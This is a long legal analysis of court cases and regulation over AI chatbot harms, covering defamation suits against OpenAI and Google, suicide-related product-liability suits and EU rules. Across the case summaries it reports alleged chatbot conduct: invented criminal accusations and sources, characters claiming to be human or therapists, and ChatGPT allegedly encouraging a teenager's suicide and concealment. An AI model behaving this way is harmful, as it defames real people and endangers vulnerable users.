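OpenAI won Walters v. OpenAI largely because of who had read the false statement and what that person knew. The journalist Frederick Riehl asked ChatGPT to summarise a gun rights group's lawsuit. ChatGPT wrote that the lawsuit accused Mark Walters, a radio host, of embezzling the group's money. The lawsuit had nothing to do with Walters. Riehl soon established that the accusation was false and did not publish it.

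A Georgia court decided the case for OpenAI on 19 May 2025. According to Google's later account of the reasoning, set out in Delaware Superior Court's *Starbuck v. Google LLC* (2026), the Georgia court asked whether a reasonable reader would have been misled in that context and whether the actual reader believed the statement, and answered no to both. OpenAI's expert had confirmed what warnings users saw, and Walters had not rebutted that evidence. ChatGPT had also told Riehl that it could not open the link to the lawsuit, which should make anyone doubt the summary it then gave.

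Walters also had to show fault. In the United States, a public figure who sues for defamation must prove "actual malice", meaning that the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. Walters argued that OpenAI had marketed ChatGPT as a research tool while knowing that it could hallucinate, or invent things. The court rejected this argument because Walters had no evidence that anyone at OpenAI could have known that this particular answer would probably be false.

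It is reasonable to distinguish between knowing that some statements will be false and knowing that a particular one is. Newspaper editors know they will print some mistakes this year, but that doesn't mean they know today's front page is wrong. The marketing might be more relevant to whether a reasonable reader would believe the answer, since someone who has been told that a product is good for research has a reason to trust what it says about a lawsuit. A company that advertises its product this way and then relies on a warning not to trust it is asking the court to ignore the advertising.

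### A reader with no reason to check

Google made a similar argument in Munich, where its lawyers told the court that users know they should not trust AI blindly and can follow the links. Munich Regional Court I replied with a rule from German press law about people who read only the front page. If a headline makes a complete statement, the publisher is liable for it, even if the article inside would correct the impression. The court treated an AI Overview the same way because it makes sense without the linked pages. The judges also said the disputed text gave no hint that it might be unreliable, so readers had no reason to check it.

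The judges added that if everyone regarded Overviews as unreliable and had to check every link, the feature would lose much of the usefulness Google claimed for it. The Higher Regional Court of Hamm used the same logic against the beauty clinic, reasoning that it would hardly have put a chatbot on its website if customers distrusted chatbots' answers. The court also said that many consumers especially trust computer-generated answers because they think machines make fewer mistakes than people.

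That last claim is the court's own assessment, not a survey result, but the experiments and browsing data described earlier support the idea that readers seldom check.

The Georgia decision in Walters and the Munich ruling conflict less than they appear to, because they considered different readers. Riehl was a journalist who had received a specific warning and could check the answer against other material. The Munich court considered an ordinary customer who wants to know whether a shop is honest. Together, the rulings leave open that some people could reasonably believe ChatGPT and that a warning can sometimes matter.

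The harder case is an ordinary customer who sees a standing notice that AI can make mistakes. If such a notice always defeated a claim, a company could use it to publish any accusation, but developers would have less reason to add useful warnings if courts never counted them. A sensible test would give more weight to a warning about the disputed statement, such as "I could not open this document", than to one that appears under every answer.

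### Robby Starbuck's suit against Google

A lawsuit by the American activist and filmmaker Robby Starbuck may let a court decide how much a standing notice counts. His complaint lists 22 sets of false statements that Google's AI products allegedly made about him between August and October 2025. They include accusations of sexual assault, a criminal record and involvement in the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. Starbuck says the products also invented sources for these claims. Google does not argue that any of the claims is true.

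On 24 July 2026 the Delaware Superior Court refused to dismiss the case. At this stage, Delaware judges ask only whether the plaintiff could possibly succeed. Google argued that its warnings would have prevented any reasonable person from relying on the answers. But the complaint did not mention any warnings, and the court could not tell how they were worded or whether the people who read about Starbuck had seen them. It put off the question until both sides have gathered evidence.

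The court distinguished Walters for the same reason, since the Georgia judge had ruled after seeing the evidence. It also noted that Delaware law does not require proof that a reader believed the statement. Disbelief like Riehl's would therefore weaken a claim less in Delaware, although Starbuck must still show that a reasonable reader could have believed the statement.

Starbuck's evidence of malice differs from Walters's. He complained publicly in December 2023 that Bard, Google's earlier chatbot, had falsely linked him to a white supremacist, and a Google employee contacted him about it. His lawyers then wrote to Google's legal department on 31 July and 12 August 2025, before any of the 22 sets of statements. The court did not have the letters, so it is not yet clear whether they identified the same falsehoods. Starbuck will also have to show that the people at Google responsible for the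 answers knew about the problem, not just that somebody in the company did.

Some of his other evidence comes from the chatbot. According to the complaint, Google's AI "admitted" that it had given false information about him to 2,843,917 users, and that its makers had deliberately biased it against people like him. Google objected that Starbuck was asking the court to believe a system he accused of constant lying. The judge accepted both statements for now because they could be true. The court may not accept them at the next stage, since a model that can invent a criminal conviction could also have made up the number of users, and it is likely to produce a confession when someone keeps accusing it.

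The ruling does not decide who the author of an AI answer is. Google assumed for the purposes of its motion that an AI answer can be defamatory, and the judge expressly took no position on the wider problem. Starbuck has won the right to look for evidence, which is much less than the publishers won in Munich.

Wolf River Electric, a solar company in Minnesota, sued Google in 2025 over an AI Overview that wrongly said the state's attorney general was suing the company over its sales practices. Wolf River says customers cancelled contracts as a result. If the court treats it as a private business rather than a public figure, it may need to prove only negligence. Evidence that Google knew in general that its model makes mistakes would then help Wolf River more than similar evidence helped Walters. The question would be whether Google took reasonable care, for instance by checking serious accusations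 against the cited pages before showing them.

### How much of this follows from the framing?

The cases differ in several ways at once, so they cannot show the effect of product framing alone:

| Case | Product | Had anyone complained to the company? | Does the claimant have to prove fault? | Result so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Munich publishers | AI answer in a search engine | Yes, and a similar answer appeared afterwards | No | Preliminary injunction; Google plans to appeal |
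| Hamm clinic | Chatbot on a company's website | Not before the false answers | No | Injunction; court allowed an appeal |
| Walters | General assistant | No evidence of it | Yes | OpenAI won after the evidence |
| Starbuck | Several Google AI products | Yes, before the disputed answers | Yes, actual malice | Case continues |

The search label did not determine the outcome, even for one product in one country. Google described itself as a search engine in Munich and lost, but the Berlin court accepted much the same description and rejected the claim. The invented connection and the type of claim explain this difference better than the shared name "AI Overview".

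Fault rules explain much of the gap between Germany and the United States. The publishers wanted Google to stop, which a German court can order without finding fault, whereas Walters wanted money and had to prove what OpenAI knew. If the publishers had sued in Georgia over the first Overview alone, they would have had to show that Google was at least negligent before it received their complaint. If Walters had asked a German court for an injunction, OpenAI's ignorance of the false answer would have been a much weaker defence, but he would still have had to address the context in which Riehl read the answer.

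Prior notice matters in both the United States and Germany, but for different reasons. A complaint can help an American claimant prove that the company knew a statement was false. In the Munich case, because there had been a complaint, the court did not have to decide whether Google must check answers that nobody has complained about. A developer can therefore reduce its risk by making complaints easy to send and acting on them, whatever it calls the product. Google handled this poorly when it replied that it could not process an email.

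How a product is presented affects what a reasonable reader would believe. A company that offers quick answers or a research tool gives people a reason to rely on it, and the German judges counted the product's purpose against the company for that reason. But the label was only a small part of what they considered when they looked at how the answer appeared and what it was for.

### One false sentence in three settings

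Suppose a model writes, "Harlow Roofing's owner went to prison for fraud." No source reports anything of the kind.

In the first setting, a homeowner searches for the firm's name and the word "reviews", and the sentence appears in an AI answer above the links. This is close to the Munich case. The sentence is complete, it answers the homeowner's question, and the links beside it make it look as if somebody has checked it. A German court that followed the Munich ruling would treat it as the search company's own statement. In the United States, the firm's owner would have to prove that a reader saw it and that the search company was at fault. A small local roofer is probably not a public figure, so proving negligence might be enough. The search company would point to its warnings, and the result could depend on whether the homeowner had to open a menu to see them.

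In the second, the homeowner puts the same question to a general assistant, which gives the same answer without searching. Nobody else's page is involved, so the company has even less reason to say that the words came from someone else. Whether the homeowner would believe the answer depends more on the conversation than on the product's name. If the assistant has just said that it has no information about local firms, the case begins to resemble Walters. If the assistant states the accusation flatly and adds that the homeowner should choose another roofer, the case resembles Munich. The homeowner might also have asked a leading question, such as "Harlow's owner is a crook, isn't he? What did he do?" The Hamm judges expressed no view on questions of that kind.

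In the third, a user asks a companion to play a gossiping builder in a village pub, and the builder says the sentence. German and American courts both read a statement in its context, and here the user has asked for a story. A reasonable reader would probably not take the line as a factual claim about a real person, even if there is a real Harlow Roofing nearby. The scene that the user and the model have set up protects the company. Calling the app a "companion" would not protect it if the same character gave the same answer to a serious question about roofers.

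That protection can also disappear mid-conversation. If the user writes, "Wait, is that true? I was going to hire them," they are no longer asking for fiction. A character that replies, "Yes, it was in all the papers," has made a factual claim to someone who is about to act on it. If the user posts a screenshot of the builder's line, people who never saw the pub scene may believe it, but then the user has published it to them. If the companion itself posts the line on a public account, as Grok did with its claim about Campact, the company can no longer rely on what one user understood in private.

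## Injury claims: when a chatbot counts as a defective product

When a chatbot's words harm the reader rather than someone's reputation, American lawyers usually rely on product liability, arguing that the company sold a dangerously defective product. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida accepted that a companion app can be a product for this purpose. Most of the factual claims in these cases are still unproven, because the best-known case settled before trial and the suits against OpenAI have produced mainly procedural rulings.

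### Hot handles: the main grounds for a claim

Under strict liability, a company must pay for injuries that its defective product causes, even if the company was careful. For example, someone burned by the metal handle of an electric kettle has to prove that the kettle was defective and that the defect caused the burn, but not that the company was careless.

If every kettle of a model has the same dangerous handle, the handle is a design defect. American courts use two main tests for design defects. Under the first, a design is defective if it makes the product more dangerous than an ordinary consumer would expect. Under the second, courts weigh the design's risks against its benefits and usually consider whether a safer design was practical. In California, once the injured person shows that the design caused the injury, the company must prove that the benefits outweigh the risks.

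The firm may also be liable for failing to warn people if it knew or should have known about the danger and the box did not mention it. Negligence, by contrast, depends on whether the firm took reasonable care when it designed, tested and sold the kettle. The claimant must first show that the firm owed them a duty of care.

Plaintiffs can sue a software company for negligence whether or not its software counts as a product. In March 2026, a California jury found Meta and YouTube negligent for designing addictive features that harmed young users, according to SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product*. California courts had not yet settled whether a social media platform is a product or a service.

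### Mushrooms and flight charts

In 1988 Wilhelm Winter and Cynthia Zheng used *The Encyclopedia of Mushrooms* to decide which wild mushrooms were safe to eat. They became so ill that both needed liver transplants. They sued the book's American publisher, and in 1991 the Ninth Circuit ruled against them in Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons. The judges held that the book's paper and binding were a product but its ideas and information were not. They feared that liability without fault would discourage people from sharing ideas. They also held that a publisher has no general duty to check whether its books are accurate, so the negligence claim failed too.

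Other courts had already treated aeronautical charts as products, after crashes in which pilots had relied on faulty ones. The Ninth Circuit left those decisions in place, reasoning that a chart is a technical tool used like a compass, while the mushroom guide is more like a book about how to use a compass. The judges added that software might also be a product if it fails to yield the result for which it was designed.

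A chart differs from a book because a pilot follows it as an instrument, while a reader is supposed to weigh what a book says. An error in either can kill. People can use a chatbot in both ways. The publisher in Winter had not written the mushroom guide, whereas an AI company's own model composes the answer. A lawsuit over that answer would also not discourage an author, though readers would still lose something if companies withheld useful answers.

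A Florida pastor's suit against OpenAI raises this problem. According to Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice*, he alleges that ChatGPT gave him dangerous and inaccurate medical advice, often together with spiritual guidance, and that he delayed treatment until he had a massive pulmonary embolism. If he argues only that the advice was wrong, OpenAI can compare ChatGPT to the mushroom book. He would probably do better to argue that the design was defective, for instance because OpenAI should have built ChatGPT to recognise an emergency and send him to hospital.

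### Where the presentation comes in

How a product is presented can affect an injury claim at several points, starting with what an ordinary consumer expects. People form expectations partly from a product's name and advertising. A buyer who reads "cool-touch handle" on a kettle's box has more reason to grab the handle. Someone who downloads a companion chatbot expects sympathy, but probably does not expect the chatbot to insist that it is human.

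A company can reply that people have no settled expectations of such a new technology. California courts use the consumer expectations test only where everyday experience gives people a view of how safe a product should be. Otherwise the jury weighs risks and benefits, often with expert help, and the product's name matters less.

Companies must also plan for uses they can reasonably foresee, including some they advise against. A chair manufacturer knows that people will stand on its chairs to change light bulbs, even if it warns them not to. Marketing is good evidence of what a company foresaw, but records of how people use the product may be better.

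A warning helps the company defend itself only against claims about the danger it describes. "AI can make mistakes" gives people a reason to check facts, but it doesn't warn parents that a child may come to depend on the chatbot or that its safeguards may weaken during a long conversation. The warning is also less convincing if the company has told parents the product is safe for children.

### Garcia v. Character Technologies

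Megan Garcia's son, Sewell Setzer III, began using Character.AI in April 2023, when he was 14. According to Garcia's complaint, he talked mainly to *Game of Thrones* characters, often romantically and sometimes sexually, and also to a character that claimed to be a licensed therapist. He became withdrawn and gave up basketball. The human therapist who treated him did not know about the app. He killed himself in February 2024, moments after exchanging messages with the character he believed he loved. Garcia sued the company behind the app, its two founders and Google.

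On 21 May 2025, Judge Anne Conway of the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida let most of *Garcia v. Character Technologies* continue. As in *Bouck*, the judge had to treat the allegations as true at this stage, so she decided several questions of law but did not find that the app was defective or that it caused Sewell's death.

Character Technologies argued that its app was a service. Florida's strict liability rule gives examples of products, such as a car, a water heater and a chair, but doesn't define the term, so Conway turned to earlier cases. Courts had refused to treat video games and *Dungeons & Dragons* books as products when people blamed the ideas in them for violence. But a Florida court had treated Lyft's ride-hailing app as a product in a case about how the app worked rather than what it expressed. The app had allegedly distracted a driver, who then hit someone.

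Conway divided Garcia's complaint along the same line. Character.AI is a product where the claims arise from defects in the app, but not where they arise from ideas or expressions within it. The alleged design defects included:

- The app did not confirm users' ages.
- It gave people no way to report problems.
- Users could not exclude indecent content.
- The company had programmed its characters to imitate human habits, such as stuttering or writing "Uhm".

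The sexual conversations and the characters' remarks about suicide were content, but Conway allowed the product claims because Garcia alleged that the harmful conversations could not have happened without the design defects. This is the weakest step in the reasoning, because everything a model writes depends on how engineers built it. Lawyers could use the same argument to turn almost any complaint about content into one about design.

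The judge also held that Garcia had sufficiently alleged a duty of care. Under Florida law, people are not normally responsible for preventing another person's suicide unless they have custody of that person, and the company did not have custody of Sewell. But Garcia alleged that the defendants knew about the dangers. The founders had earlier worked on a chatbot at Google, which had declined to release it, citing its safety and fairness policies. Conway reasoned that by releasing Character.AI, the defendants had created a foreseeable risk that they could control.

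How the company presented its characters mattered most to a separate claim for deceptive trade practices. Garcia alleged that many of them insisted they were real people, and that some carried labels such as "Psychologist". Conway let this claim proceed because Garcia also alleged that Sewell had believed the characters were real. Conway also let a failure-to-warn claim proceed, because Garcia said she would have kept Sewell off the app if she had known its dangers. Until August 2024 the app was rated suitable for children of 12.

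### The free-speech objection

Character Technologies' main defence was that the First Amendment protects its characters' output. According to George Mason University's *Interactive AI Chatbot Liability* (2026), the company argued in its motion that the amendment prohibits this kind of liability for media and technology companies.

Conway accepted that the company could rely on its users' right to receive speech. But the company had compared its characters to video games and social media without explaining why "words strung together by an LLM are speech". The judge drew on a 2024 opinion in which Justice Amy Coney Barrett asked whether anyone makes an expressive choice when a platform lets a language model decide which posts are hateful. Conway was "not prepared to hold that Character A.I.'s output is speech" at that stage, so the company could raise the argument again with better evidence.

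The objection is stronger than the company made it sound. Readers care about what a sentence means, whoever or whatever produced it. If a state banned chatbots from explaining evolution, it would restrict what people can learn, even though no human chose the words. It is also hard to penalise a character's affectionate manner without penalising its words, because in a text chat that manner consists almost entirely of words.

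But some alleged defects have little to do with expression. Age checks, reporting buttons and alerts to parents don't change what the character says, so a court could hold a company liable for omitting these features without deciding what the character may say. The character's memory and its claims to be human are harder to classify. Holding the company liable for a particular sympathetic reply would come closest to punishing speech.

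In the social media litigation, a court drew a similar distinction after the trial. It reasoned that the Supreme Court had protected companies' decisions about content but had not ruled on harm from a platform's design features, according to Boies Schiller Flexner's *What the social media addiction cases foreshadow for AI tort litigation*. Meta expects to win on appeal. Even if it loses, the distinction will be less clear for chatbots. On Instagram, users supply the posts and Meta supplies the recommendation system, but a chatbot's developer supplies both the app and the model that writes the text.

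### A settlement, then a bankruptcy

In July 2025 the court refused to let the defendants take the disputed questions to an appeals court early, according to National Law Review. In January 2026 Character Technologies, its founders and Google agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families on undisclosed terms. No jury decided whether the app was defective, and no higher court reviewed Conway's reasoning.

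Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety 2026* (2026), a guide for lawyers, treats Garcia as confirmation that courts are extending the social media approach to AI. That is a strong conclusion to draw from one trial judge's preliminary order, which other courts do not have to follow.

Character.AI announced its bankruptcy on 12 October 2026, Futurism reported. In early December the company said a buyer had won its platform at auction with a bid of over $32 million, subject to court approval. The service would continue, but the buyer would not receive under-18s' accounts or data. Investors had once valued the company at over $1 billion, according to Futurism.

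A good legal claim against a small company that makes companion chatbots may be worth little if the company goes bankrupt. Bankruptcy usually halts lawsuits, and people with unpaid claims have to share what is left with the other creditors. A buyer can often take over the business without its old debts.

Garcia also alleged that Google contributed technology to Character.AI's model and supplied computing power the app could not exist without. Conway ruled that, if this was true, Google could be liable as a component maker and for aiding and abetting. A company that rents out a general model might face a similar claim over someone else's companion chatbot, but only if the model itself was defective or the company took a substantial part in building it into the product.

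### What Adam Raine's parents allege

Adam Raine began using ChatGPT regularly in September 2024, mostly for schoolwork. He died by suicide on 11 April 2025, aged 16. *Raine v. OpenAI*, an amended complaint by his parents' lawyers at Edelson PC, alleges that he moved from asking about chemistry to asking why he felt lonely and numb, after months in which ChatGPT had made clear it was "more friend than search engine".

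According to the complaint, ChatGPT later discussed suicide methods with him, advised him not to leave a sign where his family might notice it, and offered to draft his suicide note. The parents blame these replies on deliberate design choices in GPT-4o, the model he was using, including its memory for personal details, human mannerisms, constant availability, and tendency to agree with users and prolong conversations.

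They also accuse OpenAI of weakening the instructions it wrote for its models:

| Date | Instruction quoted in the complaint | What the parents say about it |
|---|---|---|
| July 2022 | Refuse requests for content that promotes, encourages or depicts self-harm | A clear rule that ended such conversations |
| 8 May 2024 | Let users feel heard, encourage them to seek support, give crisis resources, and do not "change or quit the conversation" | OpenAI put engagement above safety |
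| 12 February 2025 | Take extra care in risky situations and try to prevent imminent harm; never encourage or enable self-harm | OpenAI dropped self-harm from its list of disallowed content |

The quoted instructions only partly support the accusation. The 2022 rule covered only requests for content that promotes or depicts self-harm, but the complaint also applies it to every conversation in which a user admits to feeling suicidal. Later versions told the model to point people towards help. A flat "I can't answer that" could also leave a desperate person feeling rejected.

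But an instruction never to quit a conversation is a design choice, and it could be a bad one if the model's replies get worse as the conversation goes on. The complaint cites OpenAI's published test results for GPT-4o. On requests for self-harm instructions, the model gave acceptable replies 100% of the time in single-message tests and 73.5% of the time in tests with longer dialogues. The longer tests may also have contained harder requests, so length might not explain the whole gap.

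OpenAI acknowledged on 26 August 2025, the day the Raines first sued, that its safeguards "can sometimes be less reliable in long interactions". Microsoft had given a similar explanation for Bing's behaviour two years earlier. OpenAI's statement does not establish when the company learned of the problem, which would matter to a claim for failure to warn.

The complaint also states that Adam's use rose from a few dozen chats a day in January 2025 to more than 300 a day by April, after the February change. The timing suggests that the change contributed, but his use might have risen for other reasons, including his worsening state of mind.

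### OpenAI's answer: misuse and the terms of use

OpenAI replied in November 2025 that Adam's death was "not caused" by ChatGPT and that he had misused it (Booth, 2025, *ChatGPT firm blames boy's suicide on 'misuse' of its technology*). The company said that ChatGPT had directed him to crisis services or trusted people more than 100 times (MLex, 2025, *OpenAI answers US chatbot safety complaint from family of Adam Raine*). OpenAI also said that he had told ChatGPT about suicidal thoughts he had had several years before he first used it.

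These points bear mainly on causation. If Adam was already at serious risk, his parents have to show that ChatGPT made a difference. The hundred referrals suggest that the safeguards worked at least part of the time. They also suggest that the system repeatedly detected signs of danger, which makes it harder to explain why the conversations continued as they did.

OpenAI also relied on its terms of use. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Pushes Back In Teen Suicide Lawsuit* lists a restriction on users under 18, a ban on using ChatGPT for suicide or self-harm, and a clause that use is "at your sole risk". The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, called the response disturbing and objected to OpenAI blaming Adam for breaking the terms, according to PC Gamer's *OpenAI says teen's misuse of ChatGPT is to blame for his suicide*.

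Product law makes the misuse argument difficult, because a company remains responsible for misuse it could reasonably foresee. OpenAI's written ban on suicidal use shows that it had thought of such misuse, and its instructions to its models on how to respond to suicidal users show this even more clearly. The ban may still help OpenAI, particularly if a user knowingly got around a safeguard, because a jury can often reduce damages for the user's share of the fault.

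The "sole risk" clause is probably weaker, because American courts generally do not let sellers use standard terms to escape strict liability for injuries to consumers, and minors can usually withdraw from contracts. OpenAI would first have to persuade a court that ChatGPT is not a product. According to National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026), OpenAI's filings describe ChatGPT as a software-based service, the same argument Character Technologies made in Florida.

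### The coordinated cases and Lyons v. OpenAI

On 3 February 2026, Judge Stephen Murphy of San Francisco Superior Court brought Raine and eleven other suits together in one proceeding, *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (JCCP 5431). Coordination lets one judge handle common questions, such as what OpenAI knew about GPT-4o, but doesn't decide any of them.

OpenAI supported the move, but the Raines opposed it, as did First County Bank, which represents the estate of a woman killed by her son. The Raines had sued months before most of the other plaintiffs, so they had more to lose from a delay. Murphy paused all twelve cases until a judge could take charge of them, and barred further challenges to the complaints in the meantime.

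The original petition covered eight of the twelve cases. Five of the eight concern deaths, and two involve minors, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). The people who died were aged 16 to 48. McGuireWoods' *When AI Allegedly Goes Wrong* (2025) describes one of the cases, in which Zane Shamblin's parents blame the upgrade to GPT-4o for his mental illness and his suicide at 23. Better age checks would not have helped him or the other adults, so their cases depend more on how the model behaved.

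The petitioners emphasise that all eight cases concern the same version of the same product, GPT-4o. This makes coordinating the cases sensible, but it also means that a finding against GPT-4o would not by itself show that a later model with different training and safeguards is defective.

Lyons v. OpenAI concerns the death of Stein-Erik Soelberg, who killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself in Connecticut in August 2025. His estate alleges that during hundreds of hours of conversation, ChatGPT reinforced his belief that his family and friends were watching him and trying to kill him. The case is proceeding in federal court, separately from First County Bank's case over Adams's death.

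On 13 April 2026 Judge Richard Seeborg, who had ruled against Meta in Bouck three weeks earlier, refused to dismiss or pause Lyons in favor of the state case. Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026) reports that he doubted the state case would resolve every issue. A company's duty to warn depends on which risks it knew of, and it may have known more about the danger to users than to people around them. Courthouse News reports that he also accused OpenAI of repeatedly misstating the law. The ruling concerned only which court should hear the dispute, not whether ChatGPT was defective.

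Soelberg's estate uses the language of the consumer expectations test, arguing that a reasonable consumer would not expect a chatbot to validate paranoid delusions and endanger the user's own family. A jury could accept this argument without evidence that OpenAI sold ChatGPT as a companion, since few people would expect this from a search tool or an assistant either.

### Nine states sue over promises of safety

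State attorneys general have focused more on OpenAI's marketing. Florida sued the company in June 2026, and eight more states followed on 14 October: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. The eight suits share lawyers and long passages of text but are separate cases (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*).

The states' main accusation is that OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe, especially to parents, when it was not. They also challenge claims that it is "trustworthy and reliable". They allege that ChatGPT encouraged suicide, violence and delusions and gave bad medical and tax advice, among other harms. They argue that its flattery and imitation of emotion were meant to make people dependent on it. Some accusations have little to do with companionship, such as those about the collection of children's data and, in Iowa,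 the testing of autonomous agents.

For the claims about false promises of safety, the states can compare what OpenAI promised with what it knew. They do not need to show that ChatGPT meets the definition of a defective product. How OpenAI presented ChatGPT therefore matters more in these suits than in Raine, where it serves mainly as evidence about design and foreseeability. OpenAI could defend itself by showing that its statements were true, too vague to mislead anyone, or qualified by clear warnings.

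Private claimants filed four more suits against OpenAI in San Francisco on the same day that the eight states sued. One concerns the death of a 15-year-old, according to Tech Justice Law (2026), the group behind the four suits. Bernard and Hendrix report that the group expects the new cases to join the coordinated proceeding.

The rulings so far decide much less than the number of lawsuits might suggest:

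| Case | What the claimants allege | What a court has decided |
|---|---|---|
| Garcia | A companion app's design led to a boy's suicide | The app can be a product where the claim concerns its design; the case then settled |
| Raine and the other coordinated cases | GPT-4o encouraged dependence, delusions or suicide | One judge should manage the cases together |
| Lyons | GPT-4o reinforced a man's paranoia before he killed himself | The federal case can continue alongside the state one |
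| Nine state suits | OpenAI misled the public about safety | No reported finding on the allegations |

### Does selling an assistant weaken the claim?

Garcia concerned a product sold for conversations with characters, while Raine concerns one that a teenager first used for homework. OpenAI can fairly say that it offered a general-purpose assistant and that most people use it for ordinary tasks. Character Technologies could not have claimed to be surprised by its users' emotional involvement, since its app offered characters who professed love.

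This difference should make foreseeability easier to prove against a companion company, but it may not help an assistant's developer much, because a claimant can prove foreseeability in other ways. OpenAI's May 2024 instructions covered conversations about mental health, and its systems could record how long people talked and what about. Anthropic found that only a small share of conversations with Claude were of this kind, but Claude is used so widely that they still involve a lot of people.

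Consumer expectations could even favour someone suing over an assistant rather than a companion. Someone who chooses a romantic companion knows it will flatter them and say it misses them, but a parent whose child uses a homework helper has much less reason to expect this. The company's lawyers might reply that by 2025 everybody knew chatbots were friendly, but knowing that would not lead a parent to expect a chatbot to encourage a child to hide suicidal thoughts.

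Weighing risks against benefits is more complicated. The test concerns the design that caused the injury rather than the value of the whole product. A developer will certainly argue that its assistant is useful to hundreds of millions of people, but OpenAI could make ChatGPT less flattering, or stop it from acting as a confidant to a suicidal teenager, without making it worse at answering chemistry questions. A companion company has a stronger argument that warmth and memory are essential to what it sells, but it can hardly argue the same about missing age checks.

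Some safeguards have greater drawbacks in a general-purpose assistant. If an assistant ended every conversation that mentioned suicide, it would fail nurses, novelists and people worried about a friend. OpenAI could reasonably defend a design that continues such conversations, but it would be harder to defend one that responds to a user's hundredth warning sign in the same way as the first.

Calling a product an "assistant" therefore seems more likely to change the evidence a claimant needs than to defeat the claim. A companion company's advertising may show what the company expected users to do. A claimant suing an assistant's developer needs internal records, test results and the conversations, which take longer to obtain. This is one reason a pause on discovery disputes matters to the families in California.

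### The European rules from 9 December 2026

American courts are still debating whether software counts as a product, but the EU's new Product Liability Directive expressly includes it, whether people install it on a device or use it over the internet. OpenAI's argument that ChatGPT is a service would therefore be much less useful in Europe. The Directive applies to products that companies place on the market after 9 December 2026, while older products stay under rules from 1985.

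Information as such is still not a product. The Directive's preamble gives the content of e-books and media files as examples. This follows a 2021 ruling by the EU's highest court in a case that a reader brought against the Austrian newspaper Krone over a health column. The column recommended leaving grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours, when it should have said minutes, and she suffered a toxic reaction. The court held that the bad advice did not make the newspaper a defective product.

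If a chatbot gave the same advice, its developer would compare the chatbot to the newspaper. The user would reply that the software was defective because it generated dangerous advice, and that the wrong sentence was only evidence of the defect. The Directive does not resolve this dispute. As in Florida, the user would have a better chance with a claim about how the system works, such as its lack of any safeguard for medical questions, than with a claim about a single wrong number.

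Under the European test, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider the product's presentation and labelling, along with its design, its reasonably foreseeable use, any ability to keep learning after release, and the specific needs of its intended users. A company that sells a companion to lonely people may therefore have to meet their specific needs. A company that sells an assistant to everyone also cannot ignore lonely users if it can foresee that they will confide in the assistant.

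The standard is what the public at large may expect, not what one trusting user believed, which protects companies from claims based on unreasonable hopes about their products. But according to the preamble, warnings alone cannot make a defective product safe. Companies also cannot exclude this liability in their terms, so a clause like OpenAI's "at your sole risk" would not block a claim.

A user could claim under the Directive for physical injury or for medically recognised damage to psychological health. The Directive also makes such cases easier to prove. Courts can order a company to disclose relevant evidence, and must presume that the product was defective if the company fails to comply. They can also presume a defect when the technology is so complex that proof would be excessively difficult, provided the claimant shows that a defect is likely. The company can then try to rebut the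 presumption, for example with test results from long conversations.

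## Laws that define search engines and companion chatbots

Product liability law covers almost anything a company sells, but some newer laws apply only to search engines or only to companion chatbots, so legislators have to define these products. Some definitions depend on what a service can do, while others also depend on what the company designed or marketed it for. A company may be able to escape a definition that depends on marketing by describing its product differently, but it has to change the product itself to escape one that depends on function.

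### The EU's definition of a search engine

The Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's main law on online services, defines an online search engine in Article 3(j). Under the wording reproduced in Prighter's *General Provisions*, a service is a search engine if:

- it is an "intermediary service";
- users can enter queries to search "in principle, all websites", or all websites in a particular language;
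- they can ask about any subject, by keyword, voice, phrase or other input; and
- it returns results "in any format" in which people can find the information they asked for.

This definition doesn't depend on the product's name or advertising. The format of a result doesn't matter either, so a written answer can count as one. The words "in principle" allow for pages that a search engine is unable or not allowed to read. *Between search and platform* (Lorente and Gardhouse, 2026) points out that even Google indexes only about 400 billion documents out of trillions of pages.

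It was still unclear whether a chatbot could qualify as a search engine. When OpenAI reported 120.4 million monthly EU users of ChatGPT's search function in October 2025, a Commission spokesman said that regulators had to assess language models on a "case-by-case basis", according to GDN Online. Verfassungsblog's *Searching for Answers* (2026) argued that the Commission should look at what ChatGPT does, but noted that no court had yet applied Article 3(j) to generative AI.

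The EU's AI Act supports that view in Recital 119, one of the explanatory passages that come before its binding rules. According to the recital, one way to provide a search engine is through a chatbot that searches the web, combines the results with its existing knowledge and writes a single answer.

### The designation of ChatGPT

The Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine on 31 August 2026, relying on OpenAI's declaration that its search function had an average of 159.1 million monthly EU users in the six months to 31 March, more than three times the threshold. PPC Land (2026) compares this with 364 million for Google Search and 119 million for Microsoft's Bing, the only two services previously in the category. OpenAI's *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)* gives a newer figure of 185.6 million for the six months to 30 September.

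The Commission explained only briefly why it calls ChatGPT a "hybrid service". Pinsent Masons quotes it as saying that ChatGPT responds to prompts "including by searching the web". Burges Salmon's *When a Chatbot Becomes a Search Engine* concludes that the Commission cares about what a service does rather than what its provider calls it, and that providers of other assistants with web search will probably study the decision closely.

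OpenAI has until January 2027 to meet the additional duties. It must:

- assess the risks that ChatGPT poses to minors, elections, fundamental rights, public security and users' physical and mental well-being, among other things, and take reasonable steps to reduce them;
- undergo an independent audit every year;
- give approved researchers access to data; and
- publish a searchable record of its advertisements, which it began showing to European users in August 2026.

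OpenAI must repeat the risk assessment every year and before it launches any feature likely to have a critical effect on these risks. Slaughter and May expect this to be harder for an AI developer than for most online services, because models and features change quickly. The Commission can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover, but it tends to act slowly. It designated the shopping site Temu in May 2024 and fined it €200 million two years later.

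### Does the designation cover ordinary chat?

Stan reads the designation as covering only ChatGPT's retrieval function. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, are less certain. They say the decision does not appear to separate ChatGPT's functions, but also that the Commission designated Snapchat for its social network and not its messaging. The Commission also designated WhatsApp because of Channels, a feature for broadcasting to followers, so a designation can depend on one part of an app.

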